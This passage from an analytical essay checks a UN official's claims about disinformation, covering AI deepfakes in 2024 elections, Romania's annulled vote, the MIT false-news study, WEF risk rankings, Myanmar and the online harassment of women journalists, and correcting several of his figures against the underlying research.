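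Their argument about cost does not depend on that line. They estimated that making something similar with actors, impersonators or editing software would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in any of the 39 deceptive cases. Someone made Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting the word "not" out of a real speech. Such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated ones in a list of falsehoods about the 2024 American election, and over 20 times as common in Bangladesh. Generative AI makes it affordable to produce a thousand different clips in 30 languages, which would be expensive at a few hundred dollars each. None of the three counts included a case of someone doing this and swaying an election.

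One explanation for the restraint is that known actors faced legal and reputational risks. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, consultants and other creators kept their use of AI obvious or flattering to limit these risks. Such concerns would not restrain an anonymous forger or a foreign intelligence service, and IPIE could not trace the source of 46% of the incidents it examined.

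Simon and Altay (2025) give a more general reason in *Don't Panic (Yet)*: persuading voters is hard with any tool. They cite a review of 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. Its best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice was zero. Voters already have loyalties, and most messages never reach the few who might change their minds. Simon and Altay restrict their argument to broadly democratic countries and conclude that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more in 2024 than AI did.

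### What the counts could miss

The best reply on Jelassi's behalf is that some fakes may have spread unrecorded in private messages. Many of the deepfakes in the German Marshall Fund's list spread first through WhatsApp groups, and researchers learned of them only because somebody passed them on to a journalist or a fact-checker. In the UNESCO and Ipsos survey, 52% of Ukrainian respondents named large groups on messaging apps as a main source of news, compared with 15% across all the countries. No database would include a fake that stayed inside such groups, but a fake that reached enough people to swing a national vote would probably spread beyond them.

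The second gap is more serious, because even a complete count of deceived voters would miss the harm. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, found in *AI and Information Integrity* (2025) that women and LGBTQIA+ candidates in Brazil and Mexico were disproportionately the targets of demeaning AI content made without their consent. A fake nude humiliates a candidate even if nobody believes it is real, and it may discourage other women from standing. The German Marshall Fund includes sexual deepfakes only when the press has reported them, and victims have good reason to avoid press coverage. Access Now's *Generative AI and election disinformation*, which expressed doubt that AI was changing election results, identified sexual imagery as a distinct harm that was going unaddressed amid panic about votes. Jelassi could have made this argument in Riyadh, where he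 spoke about the harassment of women journalists, but he didn't.

Third, fakes make it easier to deny what is real. The law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney called this the "liar's dividend". As people hear more about deepfakes, it becomes more plausible to call a genuine recording fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris in Detroit was an AI fabrication, though thousands of people had been there. It is less clear how well the tactic works. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation regained some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. Videos may become easier to dismiss as fakes improve. Warnings like Jelassi's add slightly to the problem, since they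 teach people to doubt recordings in general.

The counts set a minimum for how often people used AI, but they provide little evidence about intimidation or doubt. They are better evidence against the claim that deepfakes decided elections in 2024, because an effect of that size should have shown up in polls, court cases or losing candidates' complaints.

### Romania's annulled election

Jelassi gave VUB the example of Romania, the only case from 2024 in which a court cancelled a national election over an online campaign. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom polls had placed well behind, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the entire election and ordered a new one.

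The court gave two main grounds: that someone had manipulated voters and distorted the equality of candidates by using digital technologies and artificial intelligence without transparency and in breach of electoral law, and that the campaign had drawn on undeclared funding. The ruling mentions AI but identifies no deepfake or other AI-generated content. The intelligence notes that President Klaus Iohannis had declassified two days earlier dealt mainly with TikTok. They described thousands of accounts that became active shortly before the vote, influencers paid to promote Georgescu, and videos without the labels that election advertising requires. Several of these methods resemble those Jelassi had described in his op-ed.

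Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, and that the influence of online campaigning on voters is difficult to prove. The Romanian outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money behind one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party said it had paid for something else. Snoop's report complicates the account of foreign interference, but the political advertising should have been labelled regardless of who paid for it.

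In the 2023 survey, 68% of Romanians named television as a main source of news, the highest share in any country surveyed, and 39% named social media. But Romanians were also the most likely to say that disinformation was widespread on television. Because many people distrusted television, a candidate who campaigned elsewhere had an opportunity even before any fake account helped him.

At the Riyadh session, 12 days after the ruling, Viltrakiene spoke of interference in Romania through TikTok and Telegram. Jelassi did not mention the country. The day before the session, the European Commission had opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough to limit the risk of such interference. The Romanian case supports Jelassi's argument about platforms but gives almost no support to a warning about generated fakes.

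### New evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, a foundation that assists election authorities, argues that the modest effects of AI fakes in 2024 are no reason for less vigilance. The tools of that year are now old, and more recent campaigns have used better fakes. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake in the style of a television news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. Parties now also openly publish the kind of fakes that observers in 2023 expected from anonymous saboteurs. In the same month as the Irish election, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words he had really said to a reporter, though no such recording existed. A small label disclosed the use of AI. Most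 American state laws on political deepfakes require only disclosure, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. A conversation changed opinions considerably more than a written message from the same model. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before elections. In the United States in 2024, a model arguing for Harris moved Trump supporters about four points towards her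 on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland in 2025, models moved a candidate's opponents about ten points towards that candidate.

Those effects are much larger than the near-zero average for conventional campaigning. They do not refute Simon and Altay, who emphasise the difficulty of getting a voter's attention, because the participants had already agreed to talk to the chatbot. The effects are also changes in ratings, not votes. But attention would be easier to get if people brought their political questions to a chatbot they already use. The danger would then come from whoever trains or instructs the chatbot, who could use it to persuade people with arguments, some of them true. A deepfake tracker would not help much against this, nor would Jelassi's advice to ask who created a post.

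On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind two covert campaigns that used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russians ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

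In both campaigns the material spread furthest when it had an institution or a publication behind it, which is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution is the hard part. The audiovisual trackers leave out forged documents and ghost-written articles, and OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products. The newer evidence makes the reassuring record of 2024 a weaker guide to later elections. It does not change the conclusion that AI fakes were common and sometimes cruel in 2024, but that no one has identified a national election they decided.

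## The studies and rankings he cites

Jelassi supported his warnings with a few figures, most of which he gave aloud. Some errors in the records of his remarks may be a captioner's or an editor's. The Internet Governance Forum's captions from Riyadh contain obvious mistakes, such as "human journalists" where he must have said "women journalists". VUB's published interview quotes him as saying that Romania's Supreme Court annulled the election, but it was the Constitutional Court. A transcription or editing error is less likely where he repeated a figure on another occasion or in different words.

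### False news travelling "10 times faster"

In Riyadh, Jelassi said that a recent MIT study shows false information travelling 10 times faster than fact-checked information. In Souza's account of the Agência Brasil interview five months later, the figure was "up to" 10 times. The study is *The spread of true and false news online* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, published in *Science* in March 2018, more than six years before he called it recent.

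Vosoughi and colleagues took rumours that six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed, and traced their spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. They collected about 126,000 "cascades", involving about three million people. A cascade is an unbroken chain of retweets starting from one post, and its depth is the number of successive retweets between that post and the furthest user. They removed automated accounts before the analysis, and their main conclusions held when they put those accounts back.

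True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. No true story went deeper than that. Some false stories reached a depth of 19, nearly 10 times faster than true ones reached 10. Jelassi's number most likely comes from this last comparison, which is between two different depths. Aral also told MIT News that falsehood outdid truth "in many cases by an order of magnitude", and the Internet Society's *Fake News Spreads Fast, But Don’t Blame the Bots* (2018) used "10 times faster" in the same month the study was published. Jelassi was repeating a common simplification, though his 2023 op-ed had quoted the study accurately. The sixfold figure would suit his argument better because it measures how quickly a story reaches people.

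In a later analysis, *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) found that false stories spread deeper than true ones mainly because they reached more people. They paired true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people. Stanford University (2021) explained that if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 users, nobody could tell them apart by how they spread. Juul and Ugander concluded that the two kinds of news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mostly in "infectiousness", the chance that someone who sees a story passes it on.

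A modest difference in how often people share a story can produce a large difference in how widely it spreads. Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a falsehood was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true story. In an invented example, if each person who shares a true story prompts an average of 0.5 further shares, the expected total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2 shares. If a false story prompts 70% more, or 0.85 shares per person, the expected total is nearly 7. Falsehoods could therefore reach far more people without having any special route through the network.

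Depth is also partly an estimate. Twitter's data link each retweet to the original post and omit the retweet through which the user saw it, so researchers have to reconstruct the chain. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) compares several ways of doing this and shows that the measured shape of the cascades changes with the method.

The sample is also limited, because fact-checkers seldom examine news reports that nobody doubts. The study therefore compares false rumours with true ones and leaves out most journalism. Vosoughi and colleagues addressed part of this problem by having three students check a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical. That sample also consisted only of Twitter rumours. All the data predate generative AI, so they cannot show whether machine-made falsehoods spread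 faster than those written by people.

None of this much weakens the claim that falsehood has an advantage, but the study fits less well with Jelassi's explanation for it. Twitter showed posts chronologically until it introduced a ranked timeline in early 2016. Some of the data comes from after that change, including a peak in false rumours at the end of 2016, but for about ten years the engagement ranking he blames was largely absent. Vosoughi and colleagues attributed the gap to human choices. They found that false stories were more novel than true ones and drew more surprise and disgust in replies, and they recommended measures aimed at behaviour, such as labels. Their results support Jelassi's remarks about users as "amplifiers" better than his case against algorithms. Ranking software may well increase falsehood's advantage, but a different study would be needed to show that.

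### Disinformation as the greatest global risk

Jelassi told VUB that disinformation was "now the greatest global risk", above violence and climate change, citing the World Economic Forum. The Forum publishes a *Global Risks Report* each January, with rankings based on a survey of experts and leaders from business, government, universities and civil society. It surveyed about 1,500 people for the 2024 report, over 900 for 2025 and over 1,300 for 2026. Respondents choose the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in the current year, then score the severity of more than 30 risks over two years and over ten. The Forum treats misinformation and disinformation as a single risk.

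| Report | Current year | Next two years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2nd (AI-generated falsehoods only) | 1st | 5th |
| 2025 | 4th | 1st | 5th |
| 2026 | 5th | 2nd | 4th |

Jelassi was speaking in spring 2025, and his claim is true of only the two-year list among that year's three. Asked about 2025, 23% of respondents chose armed conflict between or within states and 7% chose misinformation and disinformation. Extreme weather came second for 2025 and first over ten years. In Souza's version, disinformation is the main risk "today" and in the years to come. This is wrong about today, and whether it is right about the years to come depends on how many years he meant. In January 2026, the Forum's respondents replaced disinformation at the top of the two-year list with "geoeconomic confrontation", which covers sanctions, tariffs and other economic weapons.

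Even an accurate quotation would show only what these people fear. Few of them study disinformation, and their severity scores don't measure how many people it harms. The ranking is also somewhat circular, because officials cite it in speeches that next year's respondents may hear. It is decent evidence that influential people take the problem seriously, but close to worthless as evidence that falsehood does more harm than war. Jelassi did not need to show that, because governments regulate many things that are not the world's greatest danger.

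He used a second survey more carefully. He told VUB that, according to the UN's Global Risk Report, many countries are not prepared for the growing threat. *Disinformation Is a Global Risk*, a commentary by Azevedo, a UN communications official, reports that more than 1,100 experts from 136 countries ranked misinformation and disinformation among the gravest risks. Over 80% said it was already happening, and it was the risk that countries felt least prepared to address. This matches Jelassi's statement, but it is again opinion, since nobody inspected the countries' laws or institutions.

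The survey also doesn't specify what preparation would involve. Jelassi had regulation in mind, but Azevedo describes a different kind of preparation in Kenya. Before elections there, young analysts working with the UN used AI tools trained in local dialects to map hateful messages as they spread, then enlisted journalists, religious leaders and influencers to interrupt them. This approach needs no new law, and it relies on the kind of automated analysis that Jelassi distrusts.

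### What influencers check

Jelassi's claim in Riyadh that more than half of what influencers post is unverified almost certainly came from a UNESCO survey of content creators published three weeks earlier. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UNESCO warns that online influencers urgently need fact checking training* (2024) reproduces press coverage of the survey. In it, 62% of creators said they did not verify the accuracy of information before sharing it. The coverage also rounds this figure up to two-thirds.

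UNESCO asked creators about their habits and did not examine any posts. It found that 62% do not check systematically, but the share of posts that go unchecked could be much higher or lower, depending on how often those creators publish and whether they check some of the time. Unchecked posts also include many with nothing to check, such as make-up tutorials, and some whose claims are true.

UNESCO questioned 500 creators in 45 countries, most of whom had fewer than 10,000 followers, so the survey also provides little evidence about the stars he mentioned. Someone with 50 million followers may employ staff who check facts, or may be under more pressure to publish.

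People tend to overstate their good habits when an organisation like UNESCO asks, so the survey could also understate the problem, which would strengthen his argument. The survey is enough to support his case for training influencers, since most of these creators admitted to a weakness and nearly three-quarters said they wanted training. It can't be used to estimate how much false material they publish.

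### Myanmar

In his gravest claim, he told VUB that a digital platform had fuelled genocide in Myanmar by letting hate speech spread unchecked. He said that one group was incited against another and that "hundreds of thousands of lives were lost". The platform was Facebook, and the victims were the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom the army attacked in August 2017 after Rohingya militants raided police posts.

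The number of deaths he cites is far too high. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, surveyed refugees in Bangladesh and estimated that at least 6,700 Rohingya died by violence in the first month of the attacks. The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths was conservative. A group of academics extrapolated from interviews with refugees and estimated about 24,000 deaths, among the highest figures in wide circulation. Myanmar had little more than a million Rohingya before the attacks, so hundreds of thousands of deaths would have been a large share of their population.

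"Hundreds of thousands" does fit the number who fled. The UN mission counted nearly 725,000 refugees who had crossed into Bangladesh by August 2018. Jelassi may have confused the two figures, or he may have said that the lives were ruined or uprooted and the distinction was lost in editing. Whoever made the mistake, it is unfortunate in an interview about disinformation, because readers will trust a number from a senior UN official.

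His account of Facebook's role has better support. The UN mission called Facebook "a useful instrument" for those spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It described the company's response as slow and ineffective. The mission also found grounds to investigate and prosecute senior generals for genocide. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. In November 2018, after commissioning an outside assessment, the company accepted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite offline violence. Amnesty International went further in 2022, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted anti-Rohingya content.

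The mission did not say how much of the violence Facebook caused, and called for an independent examination of that question. Jelassi's summary also leaves out the military, the most important actor. Soldiers did most of the killing, under orders, and military officers ran Facebook pages under false identities to spread hatred of the Rohingya. His phrase "one group being incited against another" suggests violence between civilians. The omission matters for his proposals because a regulator controlled by Myanmar's state would not have protected people from propaganda when the state itself was a main source of it.

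Myanmar remains his best example even with the number corrected. It involved a dominant platform, a neglected language, ignored warnings and thousands of deaths, five years before ChatGPT was released.

### Women journalists

In Riyadh, Jelassi said that 73% of women journalists face online harassment, 20% end up physically attacked and 33% quit their jobs. He attributed these figures to "our study", a survey that UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, an American non-profit, ran in late 2020. Some 714 women from around the world took part.

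The first number is correct for those women. The second is in the survey but has a different meaning there: 20% said they had experienced attacks, abuse or harassment offline that they connected with online violence. That category includes stalking and verbal abuse as well as assault. The third is wrong. In the 2020 survey, 4% of the women said they had quit their jobs and 2% said they had left journalism. The captioner probably did not mishear him, because he went on to say that "one third of them" have to quit. He may have been thinking of a 2018 survey by the International Women's Media Foundation, in which around a third of women journalists had considered leaving the profession.

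For *Tipping point*, a newer report for UN Women, Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025) asked women in 119 countries many of the same questions between August and November 2025. Among journalists and media workers, 75% had experienced online violence, which was not a statistically significant change from the earlier survey. The share reporting offline harm connected to that violence had risen from 20% to 42%. Of the journalists, 19% said that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had played a part in the abuse.

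A second report from the same survey, by Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026), covers the consequences. About 45% of the women journalists censored themselves on social media, up from 30% in 2020, and 22% did so in their work. About 5% had been targets of deepfakes or other manipulated images. The share who had gone to the police doubled to 22%, the headline finding of UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026). Posetti and colleagues quote one journalist who resigned in December 2023 and was living on rice porridge, but they don't give a new figure for the share who quit.

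The researchers recruited people for both surveys through professional networks and asked them to pass the questionnaire on, so neither sample is random. Women who have suffered abuse may be more likely to answer, and the researchers invited some of the 2020 participants again. Posetti and colleagues state that the results are not generalisable. The figure of "73% of women journalists" therefore covers only the women who answered, and part of the rise in offline harm could reflect who answered in 2025.

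Jelassi's argument would have been stronger if he had cited self-censorship rather than resignations. When a reporter stays in her job but drops a subject, her readers lose the story, yet no count of departures includes her. That harms the right to receive information more directly than most of the falsehoods he warned about, and 22% is a large enough share without exaggeration.
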